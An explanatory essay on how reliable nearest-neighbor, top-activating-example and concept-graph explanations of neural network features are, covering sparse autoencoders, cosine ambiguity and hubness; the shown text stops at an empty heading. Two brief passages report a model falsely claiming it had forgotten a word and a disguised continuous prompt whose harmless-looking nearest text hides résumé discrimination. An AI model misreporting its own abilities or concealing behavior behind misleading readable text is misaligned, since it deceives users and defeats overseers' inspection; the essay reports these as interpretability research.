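# How reliable is it to explain a learned concept by its neighbors in representation space?

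## Three ways to explain a concept by its neighbors

A neighborhood explanation describes a neural network's learned concept in terms of what lies near it. To find out what an internal element of a network stands for, a researcher can display the concepts most similar to it, the inputs that activate it most strongly, or its place in a graph or map of other concepts. All three methods are common in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. AI companies now use labels of this kind in their system cards, which report on a model's safety.

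Listing a concept's neighbors is appealing because it lets us describe the numbers inside a network with words and pictures. It is less clear how far one can trust such a list. That depends a good deal on what "near" means and on which items were available as neighbors.

### Vectors, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it produces a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. A vector of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and one of several thousand marks a point in a space that nobody can draw but where lengths and angles still make sense. The vectors a network produces at a given layer make up its representation space.

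The simplest thing to inspect in that space is a neuron, a single position in the list. A few neurons nearly stand for one concept each, but many respond to several, and researchers call these polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

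For this reason much of the field has moved from neurons to directions. A direction is any vector in representation space that a researcher takes to stand for a concept, and it may involve many neurons at once. The standard example uses word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to individual words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites this arithmetic as a sign that gender and royalty correspond to directions. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looked for the parallelograms that such analogies should form in the language model Gemma-2-2b. Most candidates were far from the right shape, in part because one of the main directions in an early layer encoded word length. The length of "Switzerland", for example, moved it away from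 where a country would be expected to sit. The shapes improved greatly once the researchers projected out the directions unrelated to meaning. Raw distance in representation space therefore reflects everything the vectors encode, including features irrelevant to the concept being studied.

The general assumption behind all this is the linear representation hypothesis. For an input x with vector h(x), it holds that

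h(x) ≈ ρ_1(x) w_1 + ρ_2(x) w_2 + … + ρ_d(x) w_d

where ρ_j(x) is the degree to which x has property j (it mentions a dog, say) and w_j is the direction for that property. To read off how far an input lies along a direction, one takes the dot product: multiply the two vectors position by position and add up the results. With a direction of length 1, this number is the concept's activation on that input.

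### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. Networks appear to represent many more concepts than that, which they can do by letting directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues named this "superposition" and produced it in tiny networks trained on synthetic data.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose two properties, f_1 and f_2, are each either present (1) or absent (0), and we store them both in a single number, h = f_1 − f_2. If h is 1, the input has the first property; if h is −1, it has the second; if h is 0, the natural guess is neither. That guess is wrong only when both are present. If each property occurs independently in 1% of inputs, this happens in one input in 10,000, so halving the storage causes few errors.

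The two properties are independent by construction, yet their directions, 1 and −1, are exact opposites. The angle between them is a result of the packing. In larger spaces, packing produces many small overlaps, so reading along one direction also picks up a little of every other concept that overlaps with it, an effect called interference.

If concepts overlap in this way, inspecting neurons one at a time will not separate them. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. With x now standing for the model's vector at some layer, the SAE computes

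f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i)

x̂ = b + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + … + f_F(x) d_F

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and the c_i are learned constants. Feature i thus has two vectors: an encoder vector e_i, which helps decide when the feature fires, and a decoder vector d_i, which is what the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training penalizes the error between x and x̂, and also the total amount of activation, so that most features stay at zero on most tokens.

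The best-known application is to Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

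So a good part of the activity may lie outside the dictionary. The dictionary also lacks features for some concepts the model knows, and those concepts cannot appear as neighbors. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE.

### Nearest vectors

The most literal neighborhood explanation ranks other vectors by how closely they point the same way. The standard measure is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths:

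cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. A word's neighbors are the words whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to its own. The neighbors of an SAE feature i are the other features j whose decoder vectors d_j have the highest cosine similarity to d_i.

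Templeton and colleagues examined several such neighborhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet. Near a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, they found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County were further away, and features for tourist destinations outside California, such as the Médoc wine region and the Isle of Skye, were further still. They concluded that distance between decoder vectors "maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space."

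Anthropic's summary for a general audience lists more neighbors of the bridge feature: Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors basketball team, California's governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*. The neighbors of a feature for "inner conflict" included features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22". From these two cases, the company drew the general conclusion that the model's internal organization of concepts corresponds "at least somewhat, to our human notions of similarity", and suggested that this might be the source of Claude's skill with analogies.

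The stated reason, then, is that people who look at the neighbors find them sensible, which is some evidence. But the lists mix similarity with relatedness. A basketball team and a bridge are related if people mention both when writing about the San Francisco Bay Area, but they aren't similar. A measure that picks up on shared topics would produce the same list as one that picks up on shared meaning.

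An experiment supports the less flattering reading. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder only on which of 10,000 common words occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia text, without grammar or word order. With 200 dimensions, the word vectors still formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. Overlap between the vectors of words that occur together helps the autoencoder reconstruct its input. For example, "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas", so training places the two where one reinforces the other. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

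Bricken and colleagues had earlier offered a different conjecture, that features lie close together because they have similar effects on the output. Two features that fire on periods in different sorts of text both make a following capital letter more likely, so they require similar neuron activity. Neither account contradicts Anthropic's observation, since neighborhoods can match human judgment whatever the cause. But both weaken the inference that a model with sensible-looking neighbors sorts concepts the way people do. It matters which account is right because the three would fail in different cases. For instance, a neighborhood built on shared topics could change with the mix of training text even if the meanings of the words stayed the same.

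### Top-activating examples

A second style leaves the other concepts aside and looks at inputs. *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a 2013 paper on image classifiers, puts the method in one line. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) defines the images to inspect as

x′ = argmax over x in I of φ(x) · e_i

where I is a set of images, φ(x) is the network's vector for image x, and e_i (here) is the vector with a 1 at position i and zeros elsewhere. In words: run every image through the network, and keep those with the highest value at neuron i. On handwritten digits, one such search returned a row of 0s, 5s and 6s, and the paper's label for the neuron is accordingly "lower round stroke".

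The same recipe works for any direction, with that direction in place of e_i, and for SAE features, with inputs ranked by f_i(x). Templeton and colleagues show passages from the top 20 for each feature. They drew them from The Pile and Common Crawl, two large public text collections. Neither contains the question-and-answer transcripts Anthropic used to fine-tune the model. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the strongest activations are essentially all on mentions of the bridge, though weaker ones also occur on other landmarks. For the inner-conflict feature, the top passages include people who call themselves torn and a man in a "terrible quandary".

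The bridge feature looks rather different in the two styles. Its nearest vectors evoke a region and its sights, while its top-activating examples are about one structure. This is partly because the two lists use different vectors, which nothing in the SAE's training objective forces to coincide. The neighbor list compares decoder vectors. The example list depends on the encoder vector, because neither the ReLU nor the constant c_i changes the order of the inputs on which a feature fires. Neighbor lists also usually depend on activating examples, because a neighboring feature is just a vector, and a person or program has to name it "Alcatraz", usually by looking at what makes it fire, before that name can appear in a list.

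The two measures of nearness can disagree even when each concept has a single vector. An example uses the direction (1, 0) and three points in the plane.

| Point | Dot product with (1, 0) | Length | Cosine with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.994 |
| b = (3, 3) | 3 | 4.24 | 0.707 |
| c = (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The dot product ranks them b, a, c, and cosine similarity ranks them in reverse, c, a, b. Straight-line distance from the tip of the direction ranks them a, c, b. A researcher who looks for the top-activating example gets b, a long vector that contains just as much of something else as of the concept, while one who looks for the nearest vector by cosine gets c, which contains only a small amount of the concept and nothing else. Both answers are correct, because the dot product depends on length and cosine similarity doesn't. The two orders are guaranteed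 to agree only when all the vectors have the same length. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, the researchers rescaled the model's activations to fix their *average* squared length, so the vectors for individual tokens could still differ in length.

### Concept graphs and maps

Both styles so far give a list for one concept at a time. A concept graph covers many concepts at once. Each point is a feature, and a link between two points stands for some relation between them. What the graph means depends mostly on which relation is chosen.

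One option is to reuse geometry. Li and colleagues set the strength of the link between features i and j to A_ij = d_i · d_j, which for decoder vectors of length 1 is just the cosine again. The main alternative is joint activation. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b, cut each into blocks of 256 tokens, and counted how often two features fired somewhere in the same block. If n_ij is that count, and n_ii is the number of blocks in which feature i fires at all, the Jaccard similarity is

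J_ij = n_ij / (n_ii + n_jj − n_ij)

that is, the blocks with both features divided by the blocks with at least one. They also used the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ_ij = (m_11 m_00 − m_10 m_01) / √(m_1• m_0• m_•1 m_•0)

Here m_11 counts blocks with both features, m_00 blocks with neither, m_10 and m_01 blocks with only one, and a dot means "either way".

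These formulas can produce different graphs. Suppose there are 1,000 blocks. Two common features each fire in 900 of them and overlap in 810, exactly as often as chance would predict. Their Jaccard similarity is 810/990, or 0.82, and their phi coefficient is 0. Two rare features each fire in 10 blocks and overlap in 5, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 and a phi coefficient of 0.49. A graph based on Jaccard similarity would link the common pair ahead of the rare pair, even though only the rare pair fires together more often than chance would predict. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) warns of this problem with raw joint activation, where features that fire everywhere dominate. It also warns that joint firing does not distinguish features that together encode one concept from features for separate concepts that tend to appear in the same texts.

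Links can also run from general to specific. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same small model and compared features across them. For each pair of features, they computed the cosine between their activations twice, once on only the tokens where the first feature fired and once on only those where the second did, and linked the pair if the larger value was above roughly 0.4. They picked that threshold partly to keep the graph small enough to draw. A few broad features for technical prose in the smallest dictionary split into narrower ones in the larger dictionaries, and some branches merged again, so the result was not a tree. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary corresponds to two features in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one. A feature's neighbors therefore depend on the size of the dictionary.

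Maps are the most familiar form. Algorithms such as UMAP and t-SNE are designed to plot high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions while keeping nearby points close together. In the map Templeton and colleagues published for Claude 3 Sonnet, the features around the inner-conflict feature do not form clean clusters, but those for balancing tradeoffs sit near those for opposing principles and legal conflict, and at some distance from emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt. The area around an immunology feature is more clearly organized. Features for weakened immune systems lead gradually to particular diseases in one direction and to antibodies and vaccines in another, while legal and social "immunity" are well apart from the rest.

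A map and a graph of the same features sometimes agree and sometimes don't. In Gemma-2-2b, Li and colleagues found that features with similar decoder vectors also tended to fire in the same blocks, though the pattern was weaker in the first layer. For a model of single-cell biology, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that every UMAP map of the decoder vectors was a shapeless cloud, with an average cosine of 0.0007 between pairs, whereas a graph of joint activation over the same features fell into clear communities. Someone with only the map would have concluded that the features had no organization. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) grouped features of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, by which tokens co-occur around their strong activations. This produced families that clustering by decoder cosine did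 not recover, including code-like templates and punctuation-heavy patterns.

### Four tests of reliability

Neighbors can be defined in many ways, and "reliable" needs a definition too. Bricken and colleagues set a useful precedent by listing what they would have to show about a feature before trusting its label: the concept is usually present when the feature is on, the feature is usually on when the concept is present, the feature's effects on the output fit the concept, and a similar feature appears in another model. Shi and colleagues go further and distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, from the presence of information in a layer to a full account of the computation. They note that evidence for one level need not support another. For neighborhood explanations, four tests cover most of what matters.

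An explanation is stable if it stays the same under another dataset, metric or training run. In the example of the three points in the plane, the explanation changes with the metric. To test the effect of a different training run, Bricken and colleagues trained two small transformers that differed only in their random starting point, and matched each feature of one with its closest counterpart in the other. The median correlation between matched activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is encouraging for treating features as units, but it leaves open whether a feature's neighbors recur with it.

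Coverage is whether an explanation fits all of a concept's activations or only the highest. Bricken and colleagues note that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if you look only at their top examples, while the mixture of meanings appears at lower activations. Even their feature for Arabic script, a good case, matched its label less well at low activations. When its activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script; when it was barely active, 25% were. (Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so even 25% is far above chance.) An explanation can also be too broad. The same feature did not fire on the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different feature fired instead, so "fires on Arabic script" overstates what it does. Templeton and colleagues could check at scale whether features fired on text that didn't fit their labels, by having another model rate about 1,000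 activations per feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). They had much more trouble measuring how often features failed to fire on text that did fit, because that requires an unbiased supply of text about the concept.

One test of an explanation is whether someone can use it to predict new activations. Automated interpretability makes this measurable by having one language model describe a feature from examples and another score the description. Bricken and colleagues had Claude write a description and then predict the feature's activation on 540 tokens it had not seen. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. A bare list of nearest vectors is hard to test this way because it can fit several features that fire on different sentences. For example, "close to Alcatraz and the Presidio" could describe a feature for the Golden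 Gate Bridge, for the bay, or for San Francisco sightseeing in general.

An explanation is causally accurate if it correctly describes how the concept affects the model's behavior. Inputs and neighbors alone cannot establish this because, as Templeton and colleagues acknowledge, a feature could respond consistently to something "and then have no function". The direct check is to intervene, for example by steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction inside the running model and observing the output. When the researchers fixed the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, which at least fits the label.

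The inner-conflict feature is more instructive. When the researchers asked the model to forget a word, it claimed it had, though its architecture does not allow this. The feature was active just before that false answer. When they raised it to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. No one would have predicted this from the feature's neighbors, which include breakups and catch-22s. However, steering usually produced interesting effects only at strengths outside the range a feature reaches on ordinary text, so those effects show what the direction can do when forced. Removing a feature where it is naturally active comes closer to testing its normal role. When Bricken and colleagues did this with the Arabic feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script.

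## What mathematics says about nearness

Some questions about neighborhood explanations have answers that hold for any network, because they depend only on the mathematics of cosines, distances and maxima. A proof can show that a list of neighbors leaves something undetermined, and a calculation can give the cosine expected by chance. How often these problems occur in trained networks has to be measured.

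### Changing a cosine without changing a prediction

The best-known result comes from recommender systems. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies matrix factorization, a simple model that gives a vector to every user and every item, such as a film. The model predicts a user's interest in an item as the dot product of their vectors. People often use the cosine between two item vectors to measure how similar the items are.

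Suppose item a has the vector (1, 1), item b has (1, −1), and a user has (2, 1). The model predicts an interest of 3 in a and 1 in b. The cosine between a and b is 0, so they look unrelated. Now triple the first coordinate of every item and divide the first coordinate of every user by three. The items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), the user becomes (2/3, 1), and the predictions are still 3 and 1. But the cosine between the items is now (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If we triple the second coordinate instead, and shrink the users' second coordinate to match, it is −0.8. Stretching the first coordinate by a factor s gives

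cos(a, b) = (s² − 1) / (s² + 1)

which can take any value between −1 and 1.

Rescaling the coordinates also changes the neighbor lists. An item c at (−1, 1) also starts with a cosine of 0 to a. Tripling the first coordinate makes b the nearest neighbor of a, while tripling the second makes c the nearest. Each user gets the same recommendations from all these models.

In matrix form, let X be the table of which users chose which items. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where the rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. For any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal,

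ABᵀ = (AD)(D⁻¹Bᵀ)

so AD and BD⁻¹ make the same predictions as A and B. Whether training leaves D free depends on the penalty that keeps the numbers small. Steck and colleagues compared two common training objectives:

minimize ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

minimize ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

When the penalty applies to the product ABᵀ, every D scores equally well, so the cosines are arbitrary. Penalizing the two sets of vectors separately makes the solution unique up to rotation, which doesn't affect cosines. The product penalty matters in practice because in linear models it is equivalent to a form of dropout (randomly hiding inputs during training), and models trained with it tend to predict held-out data better.

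If the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permissible choice of D makes the cosine between every pair of different items zero. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. With 50-dimensional vectors, three moderate choices of D gave visibly different patterns of item similarity from the same data. Separate penalties give a unique answer, but not necessarily a good one, and they left open whether it is the best measure of similarity in meaning.

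*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) had already made a similar point about words. Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling leave the cosines between word vectors unchanged, but the training objective can stay the same under a wider set of changes, including some that alter the cosines.

Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), a reply to Steck and colleagues, attributes the problem to the training objective. Bouhsine argues that if training holds every item vector to length 1, the vectors can't be rescaled arbitrarily, because rescaling would break that constraint. Normalizing the vectors after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling is already in them. CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, normalizes during training.

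The example above shows a gap in Bouhsine's proof. Dividing a and b by √2 gives both length 1. Multiplying their two coordinates by any p and q with p² + q² = 2 preserves that length but changes their cosine to (p² − q²)/2, which can again take almost any value. The argument works when the items are varied enough. One further item at (1, 0) would rule out every such rescaling here, and a catalogue of thousands of items will usually contain enough variety. So his practical advice stands for models trained this way, though he concedes that deep networks in general are a real problem case.

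### How far the argument reaches into deep networks

Steck and colleagues proved their result only for linear models. They wrote that they "expect" similar or larger problems in deep models, because different layers may be subject to different penalties. Later work suggests that these problems depend on where in the network the vectors come from.

The freedom is greatest when the next step is linear. If a layer produces h and the network then computes Wh, we can replace h by Dh and W by WD⁻¹ without changing the result, for any invertible matrix D, diagonal or not. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made this change in two small image classifiers. In a network for handwritten digits, the predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between a pair of images changed by 0.13 on average. The lists of ten nearest neighbors before and after had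 a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.72, which corresponds to about eight shared neighbors. In a network for color photographs, Cain varied how unevenly D stretched the space. When D stretched the most stretched direction 20 times as much as the least stretched, 37% of images got a new nearest neighbor.

The experiment shows that two networks can respond identically to every input and still receive different neighborhood explanations, so behavior alone doesn't determine neighbors. However, nobody trained those altered networks. The cosines in a trained network are facts about its actual weights, and training may favor informative ones.

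The transformer architecture of large language models restricts this freedom. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Before reading it, many models apply RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Rotating the vector leaves that number unchanged, but stretching some coordinates does not. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) therefore lists rotations and reflections as the exact symmetries of an RMSNorm residual stream. RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that if the gains are kept as separate parameters and distinguish the coordinates, the only rotations or reflections left are those that reorder coordinates and flip signs.

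All of these changes preserve cosines, so the rescaling argument, as it stands, does not show that cosines in the residual stream are arbitrary. This matters because researchers train many SAEs there, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

An attention head compares a "query" vector from one token with "key" vectors from others, and only their dot products matter. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product the same, but it can change the ordinary cosine between two keys or between two queries. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) therefore conclude, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, that these cosines are not properties of the function the model computes. Rotary position encoding, a common way of representing each token's position, restricts the choice of Λ but still leaves some freedom.

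The last step of a language model is the part that most resembles the recommender system. The model scores each possible next token by the dot product of its final vector h with that token's "unembedding" vector, then turns the scores into probabilities. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that these probabilities determine h only up to an invertible transformation. Some of these transformations require no change of architecture. For example, in a model with separate matrices for input and output tokens, we can double one gain in the final RMSNorm and halve the matching coordinate of every unembedding vector. This changes the cosines between unembedding vectors without changing the predictions.

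Researchers comparing tokens at this point must therefore choose a geometry. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. In practice, they estimate it with what amounts to whitening, a linear change of coordinates that gives the vectors equal variance in every direction. The choice of geometry can have large effects. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), features learned from an unembedding matrix without whitening were completely different from those learned with it and had no coherent meaning.

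Whitening removes the ambiguity because the covariance matrix changes along with the coordinates. If Σ is the covariance of the vectors, the whitened dot product of u and v is uᵀΣ⁻¹v. Replacing every vector h by Dh turns Σ into DΣDᵀ, and the two changes cancel, so the whitened dot product stays the same. But Σ has to be computed from some collection of vectors. For hidden states, that collection comes from a dataset, so the whitened dot product depends on which inputs the researcher chose.

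### How large a cosine chance produces

Where cosines do have a definite value, we need to know what counts as a high one. The cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. If we rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. That coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same mean, so each averages 1/d, which makes the standard deviation 1/√d. In Gemma-2-2b's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.02.

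A neighbor list, however, shows the largest of many cosines. The chance that a single random cosine exceeds t is roughly e^(−dt²/2), ignoring a factor that matters less. Among m random directions, about m·e^(−dt²/2) will exceed t, and this number falls to one at

t = √(2 ln m / d)

For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, t is about 0.09. This is a slight overestimate because of the neglected factor, and the typical value is a little above 0.08. So in a dictionary of that size containing only random directions, every feature would have a "nearest neighbor" with a cosine of 0.08 or 0.09, and the closest pair in the dictionary would have a cosine of nearly 0.13.

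This baseline assumes directions spread evenly over the whole space. If the vectors mostly occupy 100 of the dimensions, the nearest of 16,384 random ones will have a cosine of about 0.4. Trained networks also show anisotropy, which raises the cosines of unrelated items further. A cosine below the formula's value therefore gives no evidence of a relation, and even one above it may be ordinary for that model.

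Even a cosine far above chance can mean that two vectors have little in common. Let u and v have length 1. Then u splits into a part along v and a part perpendicular to it,

u = cos(u, v) v + r

and since the squared lengths of the parts add up to 1, the part along v accounts for cos²(u, v) of the total.

| Cosine | Standard deviations above zero, d = 2,304 | Share of squared length in common |
|---|---|---|
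| 0.05 | 2.4 | 0.25% |
| 0.13 | 6.2 | 1.7% |
| 0.30 | 14.4 | 9% |
| 0.70 | 33.6 | 49% |

One company's system card includes a cosine of 0.13. In a space this size, that value would be overwhelming evidence that two directions were not drawn independently, but more than 98% of each direction's squared length would still be unexplained by the other. In the same way, a tiny correlation becomes highly significant in a large enough sample, with the number of dimensions here corresponding to the sample size.

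The small common part may still be meaningful. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) rotates whitened word vectors to axes that people can interpret, and treats the cosine as a sum of products, one for each axis. A modest cosine can then come from strong agreement on one or two axes and none elsewhere. The cosine alone doesn't distinguish this from weak agreement on hundreds of axes, so one has to look at the individual products.

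The squared cosine can also understate the effect of an overlap. Interference grows with the cosine itself, so if the cosine is 0.13 and u is active at strength 10, a reading along v picks up 1.3 from u. That could matter a good deal when v's own activations are usually below 1. When a neighbor serves as an explanation, though, the squared cosine is the relevant measure, because it shows how much of one direction another can account for.

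### Distances concentrate, and hubs appear

Chance also affects the whole list of neighbors, because random points in many dimensions are all about the same distance apart. If two points have d coordinates drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, their squared distance is a sum of d terms that each average 2, so the distance is close to √(2d). Its standard deviation stays near 1 as d grows. In 3 dimensions the average distance is about 2.3, so a standard deviation near 1 clearly separates near points from far ones. In 300 dimensions the average is 24.5, and the same standard deviation is small by comparison. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, drew 10,000 such distances in 300 dimensions and found none below 20 and most near 25.

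When distances concentrate, a point's nearest neighbor is barely nearer than the other points, and a little noise can replace it with another. A list of the ten nearest neighbors doesn't show whether this has happened.

Concentration also produces hubs. Let N_k(x) be the number of points that have x among their k nearest neighbors. Its average over all points is k, since each point has exactly k nearest neighbors. In low dimensions, N_k(x) is close to k for most points, but in high dimensions it is very large for a few points, the hubs, and zero for many.

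*GICDM* (2026) explains why with Pythagoras's theorem. Two random high-dimensional vectors x and y are nearly perpendicular, so

‖x − y‖² ≈ ‖x‖² + ‖y‖²

A point with a small ‖x‖, close to the center of the data, is therefore a little closer to everything. In 300 dimensions a typical squared length is 300, and about one point in fifty has a squared length of 250 or less. The shorter length reduces such a point's squared distance to every y by at least 50 compared with a typical point, which makes it more likely to be y's neighbor. The random part of the squared distance, which arises because x and y are not exactly perpendicular, has a standard deviation of only about 35. Deleting the hubs does not solve the problem, because the next most central points become hubs instead.

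A hub on a concept's neighbor list carries little information about that concept, because the hub's own position puts it on many other lists as well. The neighbor relation is also asymmetric. Nielsen and Hansen (2023) point out in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* that if one text is among the ten nearest neighbors of a hundred others, most of those hundred cannot be among its own ten.

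The same explanation suggests when cosine similarity will avoid this problem. Ranking neighbors by cosine is equivalent to scaling every vector to length 1 and ranking by distance. If the data are centered at zero, all the scaled points are equally far from the center, so none is favored as a neighbor. Nielsen and Hansen tested this on simulated data by measuring the skewness of the distribution of N_10, which is 0 if the distribution is symmetric. As they raised the number of dimensions, the skewness went from −0.10 to 2.32 to 11.62 for normally distributed data, but only from 0.05 to 0.27 to 0.37 for the same kind of data scaled to unit length.

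If the vectors instead share a common direction, as they do under anisotropy, those that point most strongly along it again have a head start, because they have higher cosines with all the others. Subtracting the mean before computing cosines is an easy precaution against this.

How much of this applies to real representations depends on how their points are distributed. *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality* (2022) notes that concentration and hubs affect clustered data least, uniform data more, and normally distributed data more still. If a network sorts its inputs into tight groups, neighbors could be informative even in thousands of dimensions.

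It also matters whether the model uses the distances being measured. A language model compares contexts with tokens whenever it makes a prediction. Nielsen and colleagues treat 1 − p(y | x) as the distance between a context x and a token y, and prove that these distances do not concentrate as the dimension grows unless the predicted probabilities become uniform. A trained model's predictions are far from uniform. Hubs can still occur under this distance, but they must have another cause, such as some tokens being common in text. The theorem does not cover distances that a researcher computes from the model's vectors but the model never uses.

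### One nearest text, many behaviors

A nearest neighbor can be perfectly stable and still fail to explain a concept. The clearest example comes from continuous prompts. A continuous prompt is a short series of vectors put in front of a language model's input in place of a written instruction. To make one, researchers freeze the model and train the vectors until the model does a task well. The vectors need not match any words, so a natural way to read the prompt is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest.

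*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) proves that infinitely many vectors have the same nearest token under any distance measure, so reading a vector as its nearest token always discards information. Let c be a token's embedding and δ the distance from c to the closest other embedding. By the triangle inequality, any vector within δ/2 of c is nearer to c than to every other token's embedding. All the vectors in this ball therefore get the same reading, and infinitely many continuous prompts translate into any given sequence of tokens.

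The experiments ranked tokens by dot product, which is not a distance, but a similar argument applies. If token c has the highest dot product with some vector, it also has the highest with every positive multiple of that vector, so the region where c ranks first is a cone instead of a ball. Some tokens may not rank first for any vector.

The theorem alone is weak. Infinitely many numbers round to 3, but rounding is harmless if using 3 in their place gives about the same result. Khashabi and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether prompts with the same nearest text can do different things.

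They took GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and five classification tasks: two on the sentiment of movie reviews, one on news topics, one on whether a sentence is subjective, and one on what type of answer a question calls for. They also chose 62 target texts that had nothing to do with these tasks. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks, and 30 were random passages from The Pile. For every pairing of task and text, they trained a continuous prompt to minimize

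task loss + γ × (squared distance from the embeddings of the target text)

with γ = 0.01, starting from the target text's embeddings. For comparison they trained prompts of the same length with γ = 0, which were free to go anywhere, and they averaged over three random seeds. They then translated each prompt into its nearest tokens and measured the word overlap with the target text, using an F1 score on which 100% is a perfect match.

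| Task | Accuracy, free prompt | Accuracy, prompt near unrelated text | Overlap with unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Sentiment, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topic | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjectivity | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Answer type | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

On four of the five tasks, the nearest words reproduced an irrelevant text almost exactly, while accuracy dropped by about one percentage point. One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, though its nearest words formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another prompt rated movie reviews, and its nearest tokens formed a line of code.

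Khashabi and colleagues then used true descriptions of the tasks as the target texts. Prompts whose nearest words described the task did no better than prompts whose nearest words were irrelevant to it. The average relative loss of accuracy was about 1.6% with the true descriptions and about 1.5% with the irrelevant texts.

Very short prompts were harder to disguise, and the overlap stayed below 60% for prompts of only four tokens. Disguising prompts was easier in larger models. The loss of accuracy on two-class sentiment fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. The researchers attribute this to depth, since the layers above the prompt can turn a small displacement from a word's embedding into a large change in behavior.

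The main limitation is that Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for these prompts. Ordinary training has no term that pulls a prompt toward a misleading text, so we can't tell from their results how often a nearest-word reading misleads when nobody intends it to. The results do show that a fluent, plausible reading isn't sufficient evidence of what a prompt does. Their paper describes a company that ranks résumés with a continuous prompt and shows its customers the harmless text nearest to it, while the prompt disadvantages a minority group.

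### What a maximizing input guarantees

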